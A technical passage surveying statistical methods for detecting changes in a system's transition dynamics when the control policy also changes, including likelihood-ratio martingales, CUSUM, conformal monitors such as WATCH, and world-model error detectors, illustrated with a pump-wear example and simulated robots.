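The generative test kept its false alarms near 5 percent but often had less power. With five conditioning variables and a mean shift of 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, it detected the change about 20 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the linear classifier. This is probably partly because U multiplies two differences, so halving a small change cuts the statistic to about a quarter. The test is more useful when the next state has several components. In a simulation with ten outputs whose individual distributions stayed the same, it detected a rise in their correlation from 0 to 0.7 in 99.9 percent of trials.

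Their experiment with photographs of faces is harder to interpret. They predicted age from image features and compared the original images with increasingly degraded ones. When they replaced the images with pure noise, the generative test's p-values were all close to zero, while the versions of Hu and Lei's test showed little power. But the theory requires overlap, and features of noise and faces probably overlap very little. The rejections show that the test reacts strongly to such data, but someone monitoring a pump could not conclude from a rejection that the dynamics had changed if the regimes shared almost no state-action pairs.

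### Why false alarms persist in practice

He and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not explain the frequent failures of these tests, since real systems do not hide information in distant decimal places. They study the *kernel-based conditional independence test*. In its simplest form, with ρ(z) for the covariance between the regime label and the next state at a pair z = (s, a), it measures

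KCI = mean of k(Z, Z̃) × ρ(Z) × ρ(Z̃),

where Z and Z̃ are independent draws of the pair. If k is always 1, this is the square of the average covariance, so the test measures almost the same thing as the generalised covariance measure. A more local k compares covariances only between similar pairs, which prevents opposite changes at high and low speeds from cancelling.

The lengthscale of k has to suit how quickly the change varies with z. In their main example, z is standard normal and the covariance follows sin(βz), so it averages zero. For β = 2 and noise of unit size, their formula gives a KCI of 0.071 at a lengthscale of 1, but only 0.0007 at a lengthscale of 10, because positive and negative covariances cancel. At a lengthscale of 0.1 the KCI is 0.034, and few rows are close enough together to estimate it. Earlier work often reused the lengthscale that best predicted each variable from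 z. That can be a poor choice, since temperature may rise steadily with speed while a fault appears only in narrow resonance bands.

False alarms come mainly from errors in the regressions. He et al. prove that an analyst who knew the true regression functions could build a test that is valid at every sample size and detects any fixed change given enough data. With estimated functions, the product of the two regression errors at each pair looks like a covariance, even when the transition kernel is fixed. The generalised covariance measure has the same problem. Suppose both regressions miss the same curvature in the data, so that at every pair their errors have the same sign and are each 0.1 residual standard deviations in size. The average product of the errors is then 0.01, which shifts T by 0.01 × √n. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, the false alarm rate is about 17 percent with 10,000 rows,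 52 percent with 40,000 and 85 percent with 90,000.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues attributed false rejections in their larger samples to the same problem. Testing on held-out rows does not prevent it, because the same errors affect those rows. The regressions have to improve as the test sample grows.

In one simulation by He and colleagues, the test sample had 200 rows and the nominal error rate was 5 percent. With 1,000 training rows, the false alarm rate stayed under control at every lengthscale. With 200 training rows, it rose sharply over a range of lengthscales. Choosing the lengthscale that appears to give the most power tends to select one in this range, because the regression errors there look like a strong signal. In another simulation with several conditioning variables, the false alarm rate was 0.21 when the dependence under test varied with the same variables as the regressions,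 and 0.10 when it varied with different ones. The corresponding rates of missed changes were 0 and 0.08.

An analyst can measure this problem before relying on a test by fitting a simulator to the old log, running both policies in it with the transition dynamics held fixed, and applying the whole procedure, including the choice of lengthscale, to the simulated logs. Every rejection is then a false alarm, so the fraction of runs rejected estimates the test's false alarm rate for a policy change of that size, to the extent that the simulator resembles the pump.

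## Monitoring dynamics while the system runs

The tests so far are run once, on a log of fixed length. A monitor tests the log after every step, so a small p-value is much more likely to appear by chance. If an analyst recalculates an ordinary p-value every day and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, she will eventually reject the hypothesis that the dynamics are fixed, even if it is true. She needs a statistic that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, even when the policy changes partway through.

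### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose engineers know the pump's normal kernel exactly and call it p₀. Before each outcome, the analyst chooses a rival kernel q that describes the change she suspects. She may base q on everything in the log so far, but she can't revise it after seeing the next state. She starts with M₀ = 1 and multiplies by a *likelihood ratio* at every step:

M_t = M_{t−1} × q(s' | s, a) / p₀(s' | s, a).

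M grows when q predicts the outcomes better than p₀ does. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against p₀ at fair odds.

To check that the odds are fair, fix the history, the state and the action. If p₀ is the true kernel, the expected ratio is

Σ_{s'} p₀(s' | s, a) × q(s' | s, a) / p₀(s' | s, a) = Σ_{s'} q(s' | s, a) = 1,

provided q gives no probability to next states that p₀ rules out. The answer is 1 for every action. If the policy picks action a with probability π(a | history), averaging over the actions gives Σ_a π(a | history) × 1 = 1. The expected value of M_t, given the past, is therefore M_{t−1}. A process with this property is a *martingale*.

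The policy no longer appears in the calculation, so it may be random, learn from results, switch versions or even react to M. But the proof requires that the policy use no unlogged information about the next state. The operator who runs the pump hard only when it sounds healthy breaks this condition.

*Ville's inequality* turns the martingale property into a guarantee about false alarms. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero,

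P(M_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ 1/c.

If a gambler starts with wealth 1, makes fair bets, and stops as soon as her wealth reaches c, her expected wealth is at most 1, so she reaches c with probability at most 1/c. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the system runs. A policy change alone cannot raise that chance above 5 percent.

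The table shows six steps of the pump. The analyst suspects grit, so she sets the wear rates in q to 0.12 after gentle running and 0.32 after hard running, compared with 0.05 and 0.20 under p₀. She expects no change in repairs, so steps from "worn" have a ratio of 1.

| Step | State and action | Next state | Ratio | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ok, gentle | ok | 0.88/0.95 = 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | ok, hard | worn | 0.32/0.20 = 1.60 | 1.48 |
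| 3 | worn, gentle | ok | 1 | 1.48 |
| 4 | ok, hard | worn | 0.32/0.20 = 1.60 | 2.37 |
| 5 | worn, gentle | ok | 1 | 2.37 |
| 6 | ok, gentle | worn | 0.12/0.05 = 2.40 | 5.69 |

Three failures in four steps from "ok" leave M well below 20. If the water is gritty, the logarithm of M rises by about 0.04 per step from "ok", so the alarm takes roughly 80 such steps to go off. In general, the delay depends on which pairs the policy visits.

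The guarantee disappears if the analyst leaves out the action. Suppose she monitors the overall wear rate from "ok", with 0.065 as the normal value and 0.14 as the rival. After the switch to the new policy in clean water, the true rate is 0.14, and M reaches 20 after about 85 steps from "ok". *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (Chen, Tang and Gupta, 2022) presents a detector with this limitation. The detector compares recent pairs of consecutive states with older pairs, using the maximum mean discrepancy, and adds up the excess over time. The analyst doesn't need to know the old kernel or the new one. But the data contain no actions, so the kernel describes the pump and its controller together, and a new controller changes it. The detector therefore suits a machine that runs under one fixed policy.

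A long quiet period causes a different problem, because M shrinks by about 3 percent per gentle step in clean water. After 1,000 gentle steps it is typically below 10⁻¹², and if grit arrives then, M needs about 850 more gentle steps to reach 20. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this delay by starting a new bet of one unit at every step and adding up the wealth from all the bets. After t steps without a change, the expected sum is t, and if the alarm sounds when the sum reaches c, a false alarm takes at least c steps on average. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm will eventually occur, but old losses no longer delay the detection of a new fault.

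### When the normal kernel is an estimate

Engineers seldom know p₀ exactly. Suppose they estimate it from the old policy's log, where the pump happened to wear out in only 12 of the 100 hard steps. Their estimate for hard running is 0.12, although the true rate is 0.20. Suppose also that the analyst updates q from recent data until it is close to the truth. The expected ratio for a hard step is then

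0.20 × (0.20/0.12) + 0.80 × (0.80/0.88) = 1.06,

so M tends to grow although the pump has not changed. It reaches 20 after about 116 hard steps. Under the old policy, which runs an "ok" pump hard one time in ten, that takes about 1,160 steps from "ok". Under the new policy it takes about 190. The error was in the model all along, but the alarm sounds soon after the new policy goes live and looks like a change in the world.

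One remedy is to test a whole set of plausible kernels. The analyst builds a confidence set C from the old log and divides by the best explanation that any kernel in C gives of the new data:

M_t = Π q(s' | s, a) / max_{p in C} Π p(s' | s, a).

If C contains the true kernel, this M never exceeds the M she would have calculated from the true kernel. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1/c plus the probability that C does not contain the true kernel. After 12 failures in 100 steps, a 99 percent interval for the hard rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.23, so the true rate of 0.20 would not set off the alarm. But a real change within this interval would not reliably set it off either.

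### Alarms based on prediction error

A world model with millions of parameters rarely comes with a confidence set, and developers often monitor its prediction error instead. This is risky because even a perfect model's error can rise when only the policy changes. Here the error at each step is −log p₀(s' | s, a), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. For steps from "ok", a model with the exact wear rates has an average error of 0.23 under the old policy and 0.38 under the new one, because the results of hard running are harder to predict. Grit under the old policy raises the average error to 0.43. A threshold that catches the grit quickly is therefore likely to react to the policy change too. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because its logarithm is the error of p₀ minus the error of q on the same step, and a step that is hard to predict raises both errors.

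Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, monitors the training loss of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The loss measures how far each new observation moves the model's estimate of the current situation from its prediction. The detector takes one value every 100 frames of simulation and standardises it using the mean and standard deviation of a trailing window of 100 values. It then updates

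S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5),

where z_t is the standardised loss, and sounds an alarm when S_t exceeds 8. This is a *CUSUM* test, short for cumulative sum. If the loss rises by three standard deviations and stays there, S gains 2.5 per value and the alarm sounds at the fourth value, or after 400 frames.

Yang tested the detector on a simulated walking figure. After gravity doubled, the detector raised an alarm within 200 to 1,000 frames in each of three runs, with no false alarm beforehand. The program then kept only the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 transitions. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, its average return (the total reward in an episode) was about 200 points higher than that of a version that kept all its data.

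These runs show that the trailing window can absorb the gradual fall in loss as the program learns, but not what happens when engineers replace the policy while gravity stays the same. A sudden move into unfamiliar states could raise the loss as abruptly as a change in gravity, and the formula has no term to distinguish the two. The window could also absorb a slow change in the world, such as a bearing that wears over months. Yang leaves gradual drift, and calibration to a chosen false-alarm rate, to future work.

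A false alarm would hurt performance if it led the system to discard old data. After a pure policy change, all the old transitions still describe the true kernel. Even when the dynamics changed modestly, with gravity rising by half, much of the old data remained useful. The version that kept it recovered to a return of about 900, while the version that discarded it levelled off at about 716.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) also use DreamerV3, but they predict 15 steps ahead and compare the predictions with what happens. They average the absolute errors over all state variables and track the error in predicted reward separately. When either average moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the system raises an alarm and the robot retrains on new data only.

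They tested this on three machines. On a simulated walker, they halved the gear ratio of a random joint, and most measures were returning to normal within 10,000 steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, they cut the speed of one leg's motors to a third. Stable walking returned after about 5,000 steps on average, though one other run never recovered. They also moved a policy from simulation to a real model car, which made the observation error surge and led to a long period of retraining.

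By their definition, any robot state absent from the model's training data warrants an alarm. This suits their purpose, since a policy may need retraining in unfamiliar states whether or not the world has changed. But the earlier objection still applies when the detector is used to test the kernel, and none of the experiments replaces the policy while leaving the machine unchanged.

The detector nearly missed one change to the car. The researchers put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip, and the reward fell by about 20 percent as the car sometimes spun in corners. The error for angular velocity had a clear peak, but the average observation error hardly moved, probably because averaging over all the variables diluted the peak.

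### WATCH and its input monitor

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish a harmless change in a model's inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them. For the pump, the input would be the state-action pair and the outcome the next state. Their method uses *conformal p-values*, which compare a new row with a set of earlier calibration rows. The analyst chooses a score for how strange a row looks, such as the size of its prediction error. The p-value is the share of rows that score higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. If all the rows follow the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

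Suppose the score is 1 for a newly worn pump and 0 otherwise. In the old policy's 1,000 steps from "ok", 65 pumps became worn, so a newly worn pump gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and about 0.065. Under the new policy, 14 percent of the steps produce such small p-values, so an ordinary conformal monitor would report a change.

WATCH weights each calibration row by the density ratio, which it estimates with a classifier. The new policy uses gentle running 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times as often as the old one, and hard running 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as often. The weighted share of worn pumps is then

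(45 × 0.44 + 20 × 6)/1,000 = 0.14.

This matches the new policy's wear rate, so the p-values are evenly spread again. Even with the weights, this score would miss changes that cancel out. For example, if gentle wear rose from 0.05 to 0.08 while hard wear fell from 0.20 to 0.18, the overall rate would still be 0.14.

The monitor then bets on the p-values. At each step it can multiply its wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and one of 0.98 by 0.52. The average multiplier is 1 if p is uniform, so Ville's inequality applies when the p-values are also independent.

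The null hypothesis combines three assumptions: rows within each regime are independent draws from one distribution, the distribution of the outcome given the input is the same in both regimes, and the estimated density ratio is correct. An alarm can mean that any of these is false. When the researchers brightened images of everyday objects, the weighted monitor stayed below its threshold for mild and moderate changes but raised an alarm for a severe one. A large policy change could also trigger an alarm in a pump monitor.

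To diagnose an alarm, WATCH runs a second monitor on the inputs alone, and the two monitors are read together. The second monitor also determines when the weighting should begin.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

The rule does not cover two changes at once. If grit enters the water in the week that engineers replace the controller, both monitors can sound an alarm, and the rule would have engineers attribute everything to the inputs. Grit alone can cause the same mistake, because it raises the share of time the pump spends in "worn" from 11.5 to about 22 percent, and the state is part of the input. In ordinary prediction, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change without changing the inputs, but in a transition log today's outcome is part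 of tomorrow's input.

Prinster and colleagues measured how many rows of data WATCH needed to detect a concept shift in three public data sets, averaged over 200 runs. They compared it with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often a model's prediction intervals miss the outcome. The first pair of columns shows results with the chance of any false alarm limited to 1 percent. The second pair shows results with the average wait for a false alarm set to 20,000 rows, using the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for WATCH.

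| Data set | WATCH, 1 percent limit | Interval tracking, 1 percent limit | WATCH, 20,000 rows | Interval tracking, 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The speed advantage is large under the stricter guarantee and small or absent under the weaker one. Unweighted conformal monitors were about as fast as the weighted ones, so weighting did not noticeably slow detection.

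### A correction, and the problem of dependent rows

Early versions of the WATCH paper wrongly stated that correctly weighted p-values are independent whatever the distribution of the data. The authors later found the error through a review of the theory with the language model Claude Opus 5. In their counterexample, which has three observations, every p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem adds a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which requires that, given the unordered collection of past rows, the next row does not depend on their order. A controller that stops running the pump hard after two failures in a row can violate this condition. The null hypothesis that WATCH tests in practice assumes independent rows, so it already satisfies the condition, and the correction does not affect the experiments.

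A trajectory violates that null hypothesis, however, because each row starts where the last one ended. If a crew repairs a worn pump half the time, a row that starts from "worn" follows another such row half the time, although these rows make up only 11.5 percent of the old policy's log. Unusual scores can therefore cluster, and a betting strategy that detects the pattern can gain wealth even when the pump has not changed.

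*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) describes a method that relies less on independence, comparing each observation only with earlier ones that have the same label. For example, "u" nearly always follows "q" in a handwritten letter, so the sequence of characters is far from random, but the shapes of the letter "a" may still be interchangeable. The method can then detect a change in handwriting without reacting to a change in vocabulary.

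For the pump, the label would be the state-action pair and the shape would be the next state. Vovk's condition fails if one monitor covers all the pairs, because the next row's label includes the current row's outcome. The analyst can instead run a separate monitor for each pair. If the kernel is fixed, successive visits to a pair produce independent draws from the same distribution, whatever rule determines when the visits happen. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of possible visits, so a policy that stops visiting a pair early cannot add false alarms. With four pairs, setting each monitor's alarm at a wealth of 80 keeps the total false-alarm rate within 4/80 = 5 percent. This method needs neither a known p₀ nor a density ratio, but it works only when pairs recur often enough.

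### Betting against a simulator

When states are continuous, the analyst can compare each real next state with a simulated one. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring*, developed a test for such pairs. At each step, a simulator generates a next state x_t from the actual state and action, while the machine produces y_t. The test finds earlier rows with similar state-action pairs and averages the score that Chatterjee and colleagues use for logs of fixed length. For each earlier row, the score adds the similarity between the old and new simulated states to the similarity between the old and new real states. It then subtracts the two cross-similarities, each between an old state of one kind and the new state of the other. The average tends to be positive when simulated states resemble each other, and real states resemble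 each other, more than simulated states resemble real ones. Zheng and Zhang scale it to a payoff G_t between −1 and 1 and update

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t G_t).

The stake λ_t depends on earlier payoffs at similar pairs.

If the simulator is right, x_t and y_t have the same distribution given the past and the current state-action pair. On average, both are equally similar to any given earlier state, so the added and subtracted terms cancel and the expected payoff is zero. This is true regardless of how the state and action were chosen, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require independent rows, a fixed policy or a density ratio.

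Proving that the test eventually detects a difference requires many more assumptions. The influence of past covariates (here, state-action pairs) must fade, the outcome distributions must stabilize and vary smoothly, and the data must keep covering the region of interest. The proof also assumes that, given all the covariates, the outcomes at different times are independent and depend only on the current covariate. An ordinary transition log violates this last assumption, because the next state-action pair contains the current outcome. Zheng and Zhang extend the method to outcomes that depend on a limited stretch of history. The false-alarm guarantee still holds in that case, but they don't prove anything about power.

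Their simulations suggest that the test can still work there. A version that averages bets over three neighbourhood sizes kept false alarms at or below 3.8 percent across six settings with changing laws or dependence over time. Each run had up to 4,000 rows. When a large difference in means began after row 500, this version detected 98.8 percent of abrupt changes and 89.6 percent of gradual ones, but only 53.6 percent of changes that ended at row 2,000 and 24.6 percent of those that came and went periodically. In a separate experiment with known target laws, generating ten simulated outcomes per row instead of one improved power substantially, but generating twenty added little more.

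The null hypothesis is still that the simulator is right. If the simulator was always poor at high speeds and a new policy runs the pump fast, the test will tend to reject even if the dynamics have not changed. The analyst can reduce this risk by choosing a region in advance and betting only within it. A natural choice is the set of state-action pairs that the old policy visited often, where the simulator has already been checked against old data. The test then gives no information about pairs outside that region.

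### Looking back for a change point

Li and colleagues address a related question after the data are in: whether the best policy has changed, and when. They study the *optimal Q-function*, the expected total of future rewards after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max_{a'} Q(S', a') | s, a],

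where R is the reward and S' the next state. The policy that collected the data does not appear in this equation, so that policy may vary over time without changing Q.

For each candidate date, the method estimates Q separately from the data before and after it, and measures the difference between the two estimates. One version averages the difference over the observed state-action pairs, while two others take the largest difference. The method gives less weight to dates near either end, where one of the estimates rests on little data. A bootstrap estimates how large the biggest weighted difference across dates would be by chance.

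A test for changes in Q does not directly test whether the kernel has changed. If the price of electricity rises, the rewards change and Q can change with them, even though the pump behaves as before. Q can also stay the same when the kernel changes, for example if grit makes the bearing fail instead of the seal and both faults cost the same and take equally long to repair. Li and colleagues leave a direct test of the transitions and rewards to future work.

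Estimates of Q can depend on which states the data contain, even though Q itself does not. In one simulation, the transitions changed at step 25 of 50. A test on only the data after the change should have found no further change, but it rejected too often. The authors attribute this to the first few states, because the state distribution was still far from its new long-run form. Leaving out the first five steps brought the false-alarm rate under control. A new policy also shifts the state distribution, so it could cause the same problem.

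They applied the method to the interns' data described earlier, from the 26-week Intern Health Study of 2018. Each week, the study randomly assigned each intern to receive the exercise messages with probability 1/4. The reward was the intern's average daily step count that week. Step count was also part of the recorded state, so if that state is complete, a change in Q should come from the transitions. The assignment probability never changed, so this application did not test the method under a new policy.

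The researchers looked for changes in the first 22 weeks and used the last four to evaluate the policies they learned. They analysed three specialties separately because work schedules differ. They found at least one change among 141 interns in emergency medicine and none among 125 in family practice. For 211 interns in paediatrics, the pattern of p-values suggested at least two changes, with the later dynamics resembling the earliest ones.

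In emergency medicine, a policy learned only from data after the latest change gave an estimated 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all 22 weeks. In paediatrics, discarding the older data led to about 40 to 110 fewer steps a day. The period after the latest change was short there, and the oldest data apparently still described how the interns were behaving at the end.

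## Power: which changes a test can detect

Whether a test detects a change depends on the size of the change and how often the policy visits the state-action pairs where it occurred. A single number combining these two factors predicts how long a monitor will take to raise an alarm.

### The information number of a policy

Let P₀ be the old kernel and P₁ the new one, and let d₁(s, a) be the share of steps that policy π spends at each pair after the change. The *information number* of the policy is

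I_π = Σ_{s,a} d₁(s, a) × D(P₁(· | s, a) ‖ P₀(· | s, a)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A pair adds nothing to the sum if its next-state probabilities stayed the same or if the policy never visits it.

The detection delay follows from the running product M of likelihood ratios. If the analyst uses P₁ as the rival kernel, each step adds log[P₁(s' | s, a)/P₀(s' | s, a)] to log M. After the change, next states follow P₁, so the average addition at a pair equals the divergence there, and the average over a long run is I_π. If M is about 1 when the change occurs, it reaches the threshold c after roughly

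log c / I_π

steps. A CUSUM test keeps M from sinking during quiet periods by resetting it to 1 whenever it falls lower. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, rely on a theorem that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay under a given policy, for a given average time to a false alarm, when the threshold is large. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) proves a similar bound for a detector that learns its scores from data: the delay is at most about the threshold divided by the average growth of the statistic per step. A test that compares only means may use much less of the available information.

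Suppose the pump's chance of wear after hard running rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and nothing else changes. The divergence for hard running is

0.30 × log(0.30/0.20) + 0.70 × log(0.70/0.80) = 0.0282 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table gives the delay at a threshold of 100.

| Hard running from "ok" | Information per visit to "ok" | Visits to "ok" until the alarm | All steps until the alarm |
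|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0225 | 204 | 307 |
| 20% | 0.0056 | 817 | 981 |
| Never | 0 | No detection | No detection |

The last column assumes that a crew repairs a worn pump half the time. Frequent hard running leaves the pump worn for a third of all steps, and those steps provide no information about the change because repairs have not changed. A test therefore detects the change about three times as fast under the first policy as under the second, rather than four.

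Small changes take much longer to detect because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change. For a rise from 0.20 to 0.25, the divergence is only 0.0074 nats, and the 80 percent policy needs about 780 visits. Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 cuts Ville's limit on the probability of a false alarm from 1 percent to 0.01 percent but only doubles the delay.

A poor guess at the new kernel also slows detection. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) shows that the average growth of log M falls by the divergence between the true new law and the guessed one. If the analyst bets on a wear rate of 0.40 when the true rate is 0.30, the growth per hard step drops from 0.0282 to 0.0066, and the number of visits needed to detect the change rises from 204 to about 877.

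### The cost of poor overlap

These delays assume that engineers know the old kernel exactly. If they have to estimate it, power also depends on how often the old policy visited the pair. For a comparison of two observed wear rates r₀ and r₁, based on n₀ old and n₁ new steps, the chi-square statistic is

X² = (r₁ − r₀)² × n_eff / [r(1 − r)], with n_eff = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁),

where r is the pooled rate. The *effective sample size* n_eff is the number of new steps that would give the same precision if the old rate were known exactly. The table applies the formula to hard steps with observed wear rates of 0.20 before and 0.26 after.

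| Old hard steps | New hard steps | Effective sample size | X² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 5.08 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 800 | 160 | 3.09 | 0.08 |
| 200 | Unlimited | 200 | 3.74 | 0.053 |

The first two rows have the same number of steps and the same wear rates, but only the balanced comparison rejects at the 5 percent level. The effective sample size cannot exceed the smaller of the two counts, so with 200 old steps, no number of new steps would make this difference significant. The delay bound for two-state Markov chains in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also involves the transition frequencies both before and after the change.

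The shortage is hard to fix after the changeover, because nobody can collect more data from the old pump. Engineers who plan to replace a cautious controller can schedule extra time running the pump hard beforehand.

### Local and diffuse changes

When a kernel has many pairs, the analyst can add up the evidence from all of them or look for the largest deviation at any one pair. As calculated earlier, a sum can miss a large change in one pair out of 100. Looking for the largest deviation works poorly when many pairs have each changed a little.

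The table compares the two procedures for 100 pairs with one degree of freedom each. In both rows, the change raises the expected sum of the chi-square statistics from 100 to 130. Each procedure has a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent.

| Where the change is | Power of the sum | Power of the largest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All in one pair | 61% | 98% |
| Spread evenly over 100 pairs | 61% | 16% |

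The power of the sum depends only on the total change across pairs, while the largest statistic has high power only when one pair stands out. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, say that abrupt changes in industrial and security systems typically show up in only a few sensors. Such local changes favour the largest statistic. The socks on the model car's wheels were also a local change. Grit that slightly affects every part of a machine would favour the sum. An analyst who thinks either kind of change is possible can run both tests, each at half the usual level.

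In continuous monitoring, searching many pairs delays detection less than visiting the affected pair rarely does. With one monitor for each of 100 pairs, the analyst has to raise each threshold from 100 to 10,000 to keep the same overall false-alarm rate. For the rise from 0.20 to 0.30, this only doubles the delay, from about 163 visits to the affected pair to about 327. If the policy spends 1 percent of its steps at that pair, 327 visits take about 32,700 steps.

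### Choosing actions for faster detection

A system can shorten the delay by choosing different actions. Banerjee, Liu and How define a detection policy that picks, in each state, the action for which the old and new kernels diverge most. For the pump, this means always running hard from "ok", which reduces the delay to about 163 visits. But it also wears out the pump more often, and the extra wear brings no benefit if the kernel has not changed.

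Their compromise uses two thresholds. The system follows its ordinary policy while the evidence of a change is weak, switches to the detection policy when the evidence passes a lower threshold, and adopts the best policy for the new kernel when it passes a higher one. If the evidence fades, the system returns to its ordinary policy.

The experiment used a simulated warehouse where customer demand changes at an unknown time. The kernels before and after the change are both known in advance. The table gives average discounted costs over 1,000 runs, with a penalty of 200 per unit of unmet demand.

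| | Capacity 20 | Capacity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information number, ordinary policy | 2.56 | 1.42 |
| Largest information number | 8.45 | 1.72 |
| Cost if the change date is known | 4,229 | 2,445 |
| Cost with one threshold | 5,678 | 2,902 |
| Cost with two thresholds | 5,051 | 2,728 |

The second threshold saved 11 percent in the larger warehouse and 6 percent in the smaller one, where the ordinary policy was nearly as informative as the best policy.

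Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, applied the idea without known kernels. In their warehouse, the fastest way to detect a change is to keep the shelves full, because a nearly empty warehouse sells out whether demand is moderate or high. When average demand rose from 2 to 4 units a day, keeping the shelves full allowed detection after 19 days on average, compared with 175 under the policy learned for profit. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, the delays were 96 and 228 days. False-alarm rates were about 1 percent or lower in each case.

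Their detector tracks profit, however, so it does not directly test whether the transition kernel has changed. The two-threshold version compares profit under full shelves with the earlier average under the learned policy, so the policy switch can change the statistic even if the dynamics stay fixed. The researchers tuned the thresholds in simulation to keep false alarms near 1 percent, which is harder to do for a real warehouse.

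The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022) weigh the expected loss from switching controllers too early against the expected loss from switching too late. They prove that, under their approximation of these losses, the best threshold varies with the current state.

An operator may want to limit the time spent on a costly but informative action. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, propose an algorithm that starts with the costly measurement and switches to a cheaper one when the evidence for a change falls below zero. It switches back when the evidence recovers or a time limit expires. After a real change the evidence tends to rise, so the algorithm mostly stays with the costly measurement, and its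 detection delay is within a constant of the delay from using that measurement alone. The theory assumes that the cheaper measurement can also reveal the change. This would be false if the cheaper measurement were running a pump gently and only the pump's behavior under hard running had changed. The theory also treats actions only as ways of observing a process, but running a pump hard affects its later states.

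Usually nobody knows in advance which pairs will change. Veeravalli and colleagues estimate the change from a window of recent data and choose the action that would be most informative if the estimate were right. At a few set times they choose an action at random, because a wrong estimate could otherwise keep leading them to actions that never correct it. Exploring for a fixed share ε of the time would lengthen the detection delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε). They let the share shrink as the false-alarm limit gets stricter, and the delay then approaches the lowest any policy can achieve in their setting.

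Newer papers study related choices. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies which data stream to observe when an unknown subset of the streams changes, and *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) studies which interventions to make on a causal system. *FAST* (2026) presents a method for selecting groups of sensors and proves that its detection delay is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. The factor depends on how closely the selection method approximates the best group.

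### Dormant changes

If a policy never reaches the changed pairs, its information number is zero. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change *dormant*. The old and new kernels agree at every pair the policy visits, so every possible log has the same probability with or without the change. The power of any test computed from the log therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

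One of their examples is a robot with a weakened motor in a joint that the current task doesn't use. The fault does no harm until a later task uses that joint.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, extend the argument to pairs that a policy seldom visits. Records from the changed and unchanged systems can be matched step by step until the first visit to a changed pair, so

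power − false-alarm rate ≤ probability of at least one visit to a changed pair.

Suppose a controller runs an "ok" pump hard one time in a thousand. Over 500 visits to "ok", the chance of at least one hard step is 39 percent, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has at most 44 percent power. Its power to detect a rise in the wear rate from 0.20 to 0.30 is far lower, because one or two hard steps are too few to estimate that rate well.

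The inequality also sets a minimum expected loss from testing. A test with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate must have at least a 75 percent chance of entering the changed pairs. If each entry loses at least c when nothing has changed, the expected loss is at least 0.75c. Not testing can also cause losses. In one example, an untried action keeps improving while the system stays with its old choice, and the loss grows with the square of the time. Refitting the simulator does not help, because it never receives new data on the untried action.

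If the links between pairs are known, data from visited pairs can reveal some changes at unvisited ones. For example, if grit affects both gentle and hard running, a test can detect it even when the controller only runs gently. But predicting the new risk of hard running from gentle steps requires a model of how grit affects both. Parikh and colleagues work out when the visited pairs are enough to determine the dynamics at the rest, assuming the effects of each hidden condition are known.

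Otherwise someone has to try the neglected actions. The sampling rule in *Change detection with adaptive sampling for binary responses* (2025) gives every production line a minimum share of the samples and the rest to the most informative lines. If a pump controller reserved 2 percent of its "ok" steps for hard running, the rise to 0.30 would take about 8,200 visits to detect. For a fleet, when the untried action is expensive and the dynamics may not have changed, Parikh and colleagues favour running a randomised trial for a fixed period on a sample of machines, which lets the operator limit the estimated cost in advance.

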